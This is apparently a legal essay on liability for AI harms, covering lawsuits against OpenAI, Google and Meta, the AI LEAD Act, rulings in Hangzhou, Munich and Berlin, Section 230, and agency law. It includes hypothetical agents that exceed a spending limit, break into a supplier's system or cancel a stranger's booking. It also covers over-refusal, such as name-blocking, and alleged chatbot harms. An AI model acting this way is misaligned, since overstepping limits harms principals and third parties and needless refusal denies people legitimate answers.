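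Whether the alternative is reasonable depends on how an interruption would affect the other eleven. Cutting them off without explanation could be cruel, particularly to people who are upset but safe. Pausing the conversation and offering a crisis line number would inconvenience them very little. The family would therefore do better to propose the pause, but causation would then be harder to prove, because the developer could reply that the man would have dismissed the message and carried on.

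The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, are suing OpenAI. They allege that the company already uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is correct, OpenAI will struggle to argue that interrupting a conversation was technically impossible. It could still argue that self-harm is harder to recognise than a request for song lyrics, and that wrongly refusing a distressed person does more damage than wrongly refusing a request for lyrics.

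National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) doubts that model outputs suit this kind of analysis, since a model has no blueprint that determines each answer. The objection is stronger for a single bad sentence than for a missing safeguard, because an engineer can test how often a detector stops dangerous conversations without predicting what the model will say.

### Does a safer version on sale count?

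A more controllable chatbot already on sale is good evidence of a reasonable alternative. It shows that somebody can build the safeguard and that customers will accept it at the price. The *Restatement* says other products on the market can serve as alternatives if they do much the same job at lower risk and comparable cost.

The developer's best reply is that the safer chatbot is a different product. A bicycle is safer than a motorcycle in some ways, but it is not an alternative design for one. So a chatbot that answers only homework questions is a poor comparison for a general assistant, and a general assistant with a working stop control is a much better one.

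Another possible reply is that the customer chose the riskier version. In a 1999 New York case, a bus company had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm, and a bus backed into one of its drivers. The court held that a seller is not liable for leaving out an optional safety device if the buyer knows the product well, can use it safely without the device in some normal circumstances, and can weigh the risks. A hospital that turns off an approval step in its own AI agent might meet those conditions, but a teenager using a free app's default settings would not.

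This rule gives developers some reason to make the controllable version the default and to let only expert customers switch the controls off. It also slightly discourages a company from selling a safer version, because that version is evidence against its riskier one. But refusing to build the safer version would protect the company little, since a claimant could point to a competitor's.

### Where the suits against OpenAI stand

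In February 2026 a judge brought twelve cases against OpenAI together in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five wrongful death claims, over people aged 16 to 48, among the eight cases discussed in a motion. The California Superior Court order (2026) also paused legal challenges to the complaints, which delayed any decision there on whether ChatGPT is a product.

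Other cases are moving separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and in April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over his death while a state court considers a case over hers (Daily Journal, 2026). *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that in September another federal judge returned the State of Florida's consumer-protection case against OpenAI to state court. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

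The clearest dispute about foreseeability concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on when and where to attack. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued in May 2026. OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and had not encouraged harm, according to Fortune (2026).

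OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known Ikner's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But the complaint alleges that Ikner's questions, taken together, showed that he might be planning violence at his own university, according to CyberScoop. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi also disputes that the First Amendment protects OpenAI's conduct. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) reports that a woman wounded in the attack filed her own suit in October.

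Under Florida negligence law, OpenAI's argument is weaker on duty of care than on causation. A person owes a duty of care when their conduct creates a general, foreseeable risk to others that they are in a position to control. Conway applied this rule in *Garcia* and found it enough that the defendants had allegedly known of the dangers before releasing the app. On that approach, Joshi has to show only that some users would foreseeably seek help with violence, not that OpenAI could have identified this shooter. Causation depends more on what actually happened, and OpenAI can argue that the real cause was a deliberate crime by somebody else and that Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine.

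A California case raises the same issue with much more specific warning signs. An anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her while he was stalking her. She says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). If her account is accurate, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it didn't know who was in danger.

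Together these cases could discourage developers from reading their users' conversations and complaints. If only specific knowledge made a developer liable, one that never read them would be less likely to be held liable than one that did. Courts can prevent this by asking what a careful company would have noticed, and by treating the lack of a working complaints system as itself careless.

### What care would require

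According to Axios, Ryan Calo doubts that American courts will make AI developers strictly liable, and expects claimants to have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. He thinks such claims can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

Careful testing of a chatbot would have to cover the conditions in which it fails, which single questions may not reveal. A model may handle one alarming question well but do much worse after weeks of conversation with a lonely user. A careful company could also restrict an app to adults until it knows how the app affects children. The Character.AI app was rated as suitable for 12-year-olds until the summer of 2024.

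Sharkey points out that American manufacturers can have a duty to warn about dangers they discover after a sale, so a developer has to keep monitoring its model after release. Besides warning users, the developer can change the chatbot quickly, since it usually runs the chatbot on its own servers. Safeguards include the detector and the pause in the earlier example, and a person who can step in when the software's output is uncertain.

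A developer cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors are equally lax. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that tugs without working radios were unseaworthy, although few tug companies provided them. Courts treat common practice as evidence of what care requires, but they can find that a whole industry has fallen short.

Statutes can make the standard more definite. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Four of the eight cases discussed in the OpenAI motion include such claims. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A jury can much more easily decide whether a company had such a procedure than whether a model's training was good enough.

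### The AI LEAD Act

US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025 to have Congress settle the classification. The bill would make every AI system a "covered product". Its definition includes any software that uses machine learning, statistical models or other computational methods to make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, which, read literally, covers even a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

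A claimant could sue the developer on four grounds.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Does reasonable care defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | Lack of reasonable care and, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable, a reasonable alternative | Yes |
| Inadequate warnings | Lack of reasonable care about a risk the developer knew of or should have foreseen | Yes |
| Express warranty | A specific promise about the product that was untrue and caused harm | No |
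| Unreasonably dangerous defect | A defect that made foreseeable use or misuse unreasonably dangerous | No |

The bill attaches the alternative-design requirement to the first claim, and the last claim is one of strict liability. A claimant might therefore avoid proposing an alternative design by choosing the strict liability claim. A developer could dispute this because the drafting is unclear. The clause on alternative designs also uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous", which belongs to the strict liability claim.

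For autonomous systems, the most important words are in the definition of "design", which includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer could not argue that a surprising ability was outside its design. The European directive reaches a similar result in its recitals, but this wording would be in the statute itself.

The bill also covers more kinds of harm than the European directive, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, so Tom could claim for his gym class. A company might not be able to sue if an agent broke into its network, because the section on who may sue lists government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. The bill's headings, however, refer to harm to businesses.

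A deployer would be liable as a developer if it made a substantial modification to the product, meaning a deliberate change to its purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The same would apply if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the product, contrary to its intended use. The deployer could also be held liable in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. It would then have a right to recover the money from the developer, but that right might be worth little. This gives businesses a reason to avoid models from companies that could disappear.

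These rules would make it difficult for a developer to escape liability by releasing a model for others to alter. People remove the safeguards from open models so often that a developer would struggle to claim it didn't expect this, and a change it should have anticipated would not count as a substantial modification. Developers might respond by describing the intended use narrowly, so that more of what their customers do looks like misuse. The bill limits this tactic only when a developer states no intended use, by having a court infer one from the product's marketing and distribution.

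Contracts would not help developers much either. The bill bans terms that waive a person's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm the product causes. The ban covers developers' contracts with deployers as well as the terms users click through. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, adds that states could keep stronger protections and that the law would apply to new lawsuits even if the harm had already happened. Liability for past harm compensates victims, but it cannot improve the design of a chatbot that a company has already withdrawn.

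The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Someone else would then have to reintroduce it, because Durbin is retiring.

### A service in Hangzhou

A Chinese court has reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company behind the chatbot there for 9,999 yuan.

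The court rejected the claim in a judgment that Chinese media reported in January 2026. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it could not make a binding promise itself, and the court did not treat the promise as the company's own. The court also held that the chatbot was a service, so strict product liability did not apply and Liang had to prove fault under the general rule in China's Civil Code.

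The judges reasoned that a chatbot has no single fixed use and no workable quality standard for an inspector to apply, and that its wrong answers are not usually very dangerous. They also thought that a provider has limited ability to foresee and control its model's output, and that strict liability could hold back innovation.

The reasoning about control creates a troubling incentive because it treats a model's unpredictability as a reason to ask less of the company that trained it. A developer that made its model more predictable would weaken its own argument for lenient treatment. The European directive, by contrast, holds a manufacturer responsible for designing a product that can behave unexpectedly.

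The court softened this effect by spelling out what care required. A provider must screen out illegal content, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and use technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy. The company had displayed warnings and used a technique that lets a model look up documents before answering. The court found that the company was not at fault and that Liang had not shown that the mistake caused him any loss. These duties give companies a reason to take some real precautions, but a standard based on common industry practice gives them little reason to do better than their competitors.

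The ruling is also a weak guide to more serious cases. Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's decisions the way English courts do, and a wrong campus address is far less serious than a death. The judges' argument that wrong answers are rarely dangerous would be difficult to make about a chatbot that gave medical advice.

Treating a chatbot as a service is not always lenient on its developer, as a new American case suggests. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If a court judged the advice by the standard of a competent doctor, OpenAI would face a demanding test. A warning that answers may be wrong would not excuse a doctor who gave the same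 advice.

### Britain's 1987 definition

British product law still follows the European directive of 1985, which the EU has now replaced. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and goods are generally physical things. In a 1996 case about a council's faulty tax software, a senior English judge said that a disk carrying a program is goods but that the program alone is not. He was interpreting different legislation, and the point did not decide the case, so it remains uncertain whether downloaded software is a product under the 1987 Act.

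If Ines had bought her heating system in Manchester, she could probably have sued under the Act, because the software came as part of a device. If she had instead followed advice from a chatbot on a website, she would probably have had to sue for negligence or breach of contract. This difference doesn't depend on which system was more dangerous or which developer had more control.

Even when the Act applies, it suits software badly. It keeps the old defence for defects that arose after sale, and the heating company could try this against Ines even if it could still update her system. It also keeps a version of the development-risk defence, which depends on whether a producer of similar products could have been expected to discover the defect.

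Contract law gives paying customers some protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, however careful the supplier was, while a service need only be provided with reasonable care and skill. A chatbot subscription could involve both. The Act also stops a business from using its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. These protections do not help people who have no contract with the company, who usually have to claim in negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms, which makes such a claim harder.

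The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, announced a review of product liability in 2025, partly because of software and AI. If a reform only added software to the definition of a product, cloud chatbots would come under strict liability, but both defences would remain. A developer would still have an advantage if the dangerous behavior appeared after the sale, unless the reform also made it responsible for software it still controls.

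## When is the company the publisher of what its AI says?

If a chatbot falsely calls someone a fraudster, that person may not need to argue about whether the chatbot is a product or a service. Their complaint is that the company said something untrue. The company can answer that it said nothing, and that the words came from other people's websites, the user's question or a machine.

A newspaper that prints a reader's letter accusing a shopkeeper of theft is a publisher, because an editor read the letter and chose to print it. A company that runs an online message board is usually a host. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for a user's illegal post if it doesn't know about the post, or if it removes the post promptly after finding out. This leniency makes sense because nobody could read every post in advance and the victim can still sue the person who wrote it. The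 second reason doesn't apply when an AI system invents an accusation, because the victim has no author to sue.

### Google's answer about a Munich publisher

The Munich Regional Court dealt with this problem in May 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. In January, a search for a publisher's online shop plus the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the overview linked the publisher and one of its companies to subscription traps, frequent name changes and ignored letters, and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about an unrelated business, which mentioned neither the publisher nor its company.

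The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. On 28 May the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

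German law distinguishes between a party that causes a harm directly and one that contributes to somebody else's wrong. Search engines normally only contribute, by making other people's pages easier to find, so they have to act only once someone points out an obvious violation. The court held that Google had caused this harm directly, and gave several reasons:

- The overview evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings. It also asserted a connection between the publishers and the other business that none of the linked pages made.
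- Only Google could influence the AI system and its algorithms.
- Google could have checked the overview. A search engine has no easy way to find out whether a stranger's web page is true, but it can compare its own summary with the pages the summary is based on.
- The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the accusation.

Google argued that sensible users would follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared users who read only the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A headline that makes a complete statement can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

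By the time of the judgment, Google's new overviews told searchers not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed a binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old statements again. This unpredictability counted against Google, whereas the Hangzhou court treated it as a reason for leniency towards a chatbot's provider. The judges also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, since the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The American judge in *Garcia* had similar doubts about whether a chatbot's output was speech.

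Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling's practical reach is narrower than the headlines suggested. German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind, but it generally does for damages, which the publishers did not seek. The court also did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained. Google told Reuters in June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

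### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached nearly the opposite view of the same feature. A perfume distributor objected that Google's AI named cheap imitations of its brands when users asked for "scent twins". In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges rejected the claim. They thought a reasonably attentive user would see the overview as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write its own content. They also found that Google did not steer the AI's output, which depended on what other people had published.

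The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin case turned on trade mark law, which applies only if a company uses the mark in its own commercial communication, a stricter condition than the Munich court had to consider. The Berlin overviews also summarised comparisons that other websites had made, while the Munich overview made an accusation that appeared in none of its sources. An operator is closer to a host when its system accurately reports what others have written than when it produces claims of its own.

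The Berlin and Munich rulings conflict more seriously over control. The Berlin judges noted that nothing suggested Google favoured its advertisers' websites, and treated its lack of influence over the choice of sources as a reason not to hold it responsible. By that reasoning, a company that began to filter out unreliable websites would weaken its defence, because it would have more influence over the answers. The Munich reasoning avoids this problem because it holds the company responsible for building and offering the system, however little the company interferes with individual answers.

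Other German judges have looked at who controls the output. In November 2025, another chamber of the Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which manages music rights, over song lyrics in ChatGPT, according to the European Commission's *German court rules in favour of music rights management organisation against OpenAI* (2025). According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), OpenAI was liable because it controlled the infringing output. A user who provokes an infringement may take over that control, but typing a simple prompt is not enough. The case was pending in a higher court in the spring of 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed on the social network X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact.

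### Section 230, step by step

American law draws the line between hosts and speakers in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. In 1991, a New York court declined to treat the online service CompuServe as the publisher of what appeared on its forums, because CompuServe did not review it. Four years later, another New York court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy removed offensive posts. A company could therefore reduce its liability by moderating nothing. Congress wanted to remove this "perverse incentive", according to the appeals court opinion in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (FindLaw).

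The main provision defeats a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes websites, apps and search engines.
2. The claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. The information came from "another information content provider", meaning somebody else who is responsible for creating or developing it.

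In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Rohingya plaintiffs, who alleged that Facebook posts had incited violence against them in Myanmar. The claims failed because third parties had written the posts, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026).

A defamation suit over a chatbot will usually meet the first two conditions, so the argument is about the third. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a developer can be one even if others are too. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing website Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the company had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site lost its protection for a questionnaire that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation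 and whether they had children, but kept it for a box where users could write whatever they liked.

If a chatbot invents an accusation of embezzlement, the chatbot has supplied the part of the answer that makes it defamatory. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two politicians who wrote the section, have said the same.

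There is a respectable argument that the statute does protect AI companies. It covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which is a fair description of a system that summarises web pages. A language model learned from text other people wrote, and it responds to a question the user wrote. Courts have also shielded companies from liability for automated mistakes. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Google after a search preview placed a man's name beside the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case listed on the same page. Supporters add that start-ups could not survive a lawsuit over every false sentence.

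This argument is much stronger for a faithful summary than for an invention. If a newspaper falsely accuses somebody of theft and an AI summary repeats the accusation accurately, the newspaper supplied the defamatory part and the victim can sue it. If the model made up the accusation, no other content provider supplied it. The search preview is a harder case, because Google copied words that were on the page and only their arrangement misled readers. If courts allowed suits only over what a model invented, developers would have a reason to keep answers close to their sources and to show where each statement came from.

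Developers have been slow to test the defence. Character Technologies did not rely on it in *Garcia*, and neither did OpenAI in the main defamation case against the company.

### Why it matters that Section 230 is only a defence

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit issued a procedural ruling that makes Section 230 less valuable. The appeal came from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram are addictive and unsafe for young people. A trial judge had let many of the claims continue, and Meta wanted to appeal immediately, arguing that Section 230 spared it from being sued at all.

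The panel dismissed the appeal because it held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, agreeing with a 2016 decision from the Tenth Circuit. An immunity from suit protects a defendant from going through a trial, so it would be worthless if the defendant could appeal only afterwards. But a court can enforce a defence to liability after the trial by reversing the judgment. The judges did not decide whether Section 230 protected Meta, and they did not discuss AI.

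Meta had pointed to the statute's wording that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The panel answered that these words might cover requests for injunctions, or might be redundant. EFF criticises the second explanation because courts normally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. It also objects to the panel's remark that earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had used "immunity" loosely.

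Companies that lose a Section 230 argument now usually have to wait until the end of the case to appeal, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains. A trial judge can still dismiss a weak claim at the start or permit an early appeal. But a developer that loses the first argument may face a full trial before a higher court considers whether Section 230 covers generated text. That prospect will push some developers to settle, and it gives developers a reason to make their products accurate rather than rely on an untested defence.

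Congress could settle the question. In 2023 Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230's protection from claims involving generative AI, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. In December 2025 Dick Durbin and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham proposed repealing the whole section two years after enactment. Repeal would go much further, because it would also remove protection from companies that only host what people write. The repeal bill, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

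### What the person defamed still has to prove

A developer that cannot use Section 230 may still win a defamation suit. Under American law, the claimant must show that a false statement of fact reached someone else and that the defendant was at fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence.

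*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how hard these requirements are to meet. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, had embezzled money from a charity. The real lawsuit did not involve Walters. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it.

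In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and its earlier statement that it could not open the link. Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. The judge refused to treat releasing a system known to make mistakes as negligent in itself, since that would come close to strict liability. There was no evidence that anybody at OpenAI knew of the statement, so Walters could not prove actual malice. He also admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he had never asked for a correction.

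The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric has stronger facts. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely described the company as being sued by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the false claim. If it can prove that, Google will find it hard to argue that no reasonable reader would believe an overview. Wolf River may also count as a private party, in which case it would need to prove only negligence. No court had ruled on these issues by the end of 2025.

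The activist Robby Starbuck's suits depend more on what the company knew. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely connected him with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and had kept doing so in some form after he complained. The parties settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. In October 2025 he sued Google over false claims about him, including claims of sexual assault. Google has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he has not identified anyone who was misled. Starbuck says he had warned Google repeatedly, which matters because a warning can give a company the knowledge that Walters could not prove.

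A disclaimer helped OpenAI in Georgia, while Google's argument that users know not to trust AI failed in Munich. This is partly because the readers saw different things. ChatGPT had specifically warned Riehl that it could not read the document, but the Munich overview began with "Yes" and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. Courts should be especially wary of general disclaimers. A line saying that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, and people who see it every day soon stop noticing it. If courts treat it as decisive, it reduces the developer's expected liability without doing much to reduce the harm.

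### Accuracy, silence and not looking

A company that is legally responsible for what its AI system says has a reason to make the system accurate. It can check each answer against its sources, refuse to repeat accusations that it cannot trace to a source, and correct mistakes quickly, all of which require a more controllable system. Legal protection for companies that host other people's content instead gives a company a reason to present its own output as such content and to avoid any involvement that would make it look like an author.

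When liability depends on what a company knew, the company can benefit from not looking for problems, both in defamation cases and in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and violence. American courts limit this by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. Under the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its protection from liability merely because it checks content in good faith. Both rules give a company less reason to look for problems than a negligence standard does.

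Publisher liability can also lead companies to withhold useful answers. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Munich and Berlin rulings, warns that attributing every answer to the provider encourages overly restrictive moderation. Suppose an AI overview warns searchers about suspicious shops, and 98% of its warnings are right. Each correct warning saves searchers $100, and each wrong one costs an honest shop $1,000. The average warning produces $98 in savings and $20 in harm, a net gain of $78. But if the search company earns only $1 per warning and has to pay for all the harm, it loses $19 on average and is better off not giving the warnings.

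A rule that made the company liable only if it ignored a complaint would solve that problem. If every wrong warning led to a complaint, the company would have to correct one answer in 50, so publishing would be profitable as long as each correction cost less than $50. But the honest shop would bear the loss until the correction, and the company would have little reason to prevent mistakes. If a correction cost $20, halving the error rate would save the company 20 cents an answer while preventing up to $10 of harm.

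Over-refusal already happens. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been to prison for bribery. Blocking a name prevents false statements about that person, but it also prevents true ones and affects everyone else with the same name.

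The Munich court's point about checking suggests a reasonable compromise. A company should be liable for a false accusation that it could have caught by checking the AI's sources, whether or not anybody complained. It should be liable for other false statements if it fails to correct them promptly after a complaint. This would encourage easy and useful precautions without making the company guarantee the truth of everything its AI repeats from the internet. This rule would work best for systems that cite sources. For a chatbot answering from its training alone, a court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have let it accuse a named person of a crime at all.

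Publisher liability does much less about harmful actions. When Lena's agent cancelled Tom's place in a gym class, the harm did not depend on anyone believing a false statement, and a correction would not have got him back in. Section 230 would also do little to protect the developer, since Tom would be complaining about the cancellation, not about information that somebody else had provided.

The publisher category fits better if the agent tells the gym that Tom is suspended for harassment. The gym would probably think the message came from Lena, particularly if the agent used her email account, but she had asked only for a place in the class. By analogy with the GEMA ruling, the company that controlled the model would be responsible for the words because Lena's request was so simple. A court could decide differently if Lena had told the agent to say whatever it took to get her a place.

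## What happens if agency law applies to an AI system?

Agency law determines when a human agent's acts, such as placing orders or spending money, bind the person the agent acts for (the principal). AI agents also do these things, but a program cannot agree to act for someone or owe duties, so courts could apply most of this law to AI only by analogy.

Suppose Priya, who owns a bakery, tells an AI purchasing agent to buy a month's flour for no more than $2,000. A mill offers a bulk discount, and the agent orders $5,000 worth.

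### Does Priya have to pay?

If a human buyer had placed the order, a court would start with **actual authority**, which covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent could reasonably understand as part of the job. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares it to the specification of a computer program, which can never list everything. Priya didn't name a mill or a delivery date, so the buyer could choose both. But she did set a limit, and the buyer had no authority to exceed it, even to get a discount.

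The mill might still hold Priya to the order under **apparent authority**. It would have to show that her own words or conduct led it to reasonably believe the buyer had authority. If she had paid for several $5,000 orders placed by the same buyer, the mill would have a good case, because nobody told it about the new limit. The buyer's assurance would not be enough. By analogy, an AI agent cannot create apparent authority just by writing that it may spend $5,000, although Priya might create it by connecting the agent to the bakery's trade account.

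Priya can also accept the order afterwards, which lawyers call **ratification**. If she finds out about the order and bakes with the flour anyway, she has to pay for all of it. She can't keep $2,000 worth at the bulk price and send back the rest. Ratification generally requires her to know the important facts, so an entry in an activity log that she never opens should not count as knowledge. A developer could give her a choice by flagging the order before the flour ships.

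The statutes on electronic contracts may bind Priya more directly, by treating the program's order as her own. Unlike those statutes, agency law can make a human agent liable for exceeding their authority. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent with $100 to spend on a delivery spends $150 and has to cover the extra $50. If Priya is not bound, the mill can sue a human buyer for claiming authority they lacked. These penalties help keep human agents within their instructions. An AI agent has no money to lose, so Priya or the mill bears the loss unless the law makes the developer or deployer liable in the agent's place.

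### Loyalty and care

An agent owes the principal a duty of care, which requires the competence and diligence normal for that kind of work. A buyer who misread the limit would breach this duty. The agent also owes a duty of loyalty, which requires acting for the principal's benefit and would be breached if the buyer took a secret commission from the mill.

The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to software. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that conflicts of interest are uncommon because AI systems have no interests of their own, and that the real danger is "excessive loyalty". Her example is a robot that is told to touch its left ear with its right hand and tries to reach it through its own head. Riedl and Desai point out that the company running the agent does have interests, as in the case of the shopping agent that favoured retailers who shared revenue. They want developers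 to train agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they are acting for.

Disloyalty and excessive loyalty are both real problems. Disloyalty would cost Priya money, while excessive loyalty is more likely to hurt strangers, as when Lena's agent took Tom's place at the gym. An agent's duties to its principal do little to protect strangers, who have to rely on vicarious liability instead.

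### Lior's analogy to employers

Suppose the mill has sold out, and Priya's agent breaks into its ordering system and cancels another bakery's delivery. If an employee had done this within the **scope of employment**, the employer could be liable even without having been careless. The scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Courts call a small departure a detour, such as a van driver stopping for coffee between deliveries, and a large one a frolic, such as the driver taking the van away for the weekend.

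Vicarious liability strictly requires a wrong by a legal person, which an AI system is not. Lior would solve this by making the people or companies behind the system directly liable, whether or not they were at fault. They would then have a reason to train and monitor the system well, and to use it less where it is dangerous. She notes that in practice a principal may be able to insure against vicarious liability but not against direct liability.

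Lior considers two ways of identifying the principal. Under the first, which she draws from Israel's agency statute, the principal is whoever sent the agent on its mission, which would be Priya. Under the second, based on American law, it is whoever is best able to supervise and guide the system. Lior prefers the second because it puts the cost on someone who can reduce it. In one of her examples, a security robot runs over a small child at a shopping mall. The mall is a principal if it chose the robot's route and could monitor the robot, and the designer is also a principal if it knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software.

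On that approach, the developer would be the principal if the purchasing agent exceeded a limit it had received correctly. The deployer would be the principal if its settings never passed the limit on to the agent, and Priya might be if she had switched off a spending cap. More than one of them could qualify, in which case Lior would hold them jointly and severally liable.

Lior opposes naming the principal in legislation because control varies from case to case. Deciding each case separately is fair to the parties, but it makes liability hard to predict or insure. It also gives a company a reason to hand supervision to someone else, just as employer liability gives companies a reason to use contractors. Lior expects designers to be the usual principals while the technology is young, and operators to take over as its use spreads. That shift seems doubtful for AI agents that run on their developers'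 own servers, where the developer can still retrain, restrict or stop them.

### Judging conduct without intentions

Under Lior's rule, courts don't need to ask whether the AI system behaved badly. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, keep that question but change how courts would answer it. Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. If courts applied these rules literally to software, which has no intentions, a company could avoid liability by replacing its staff with AI.

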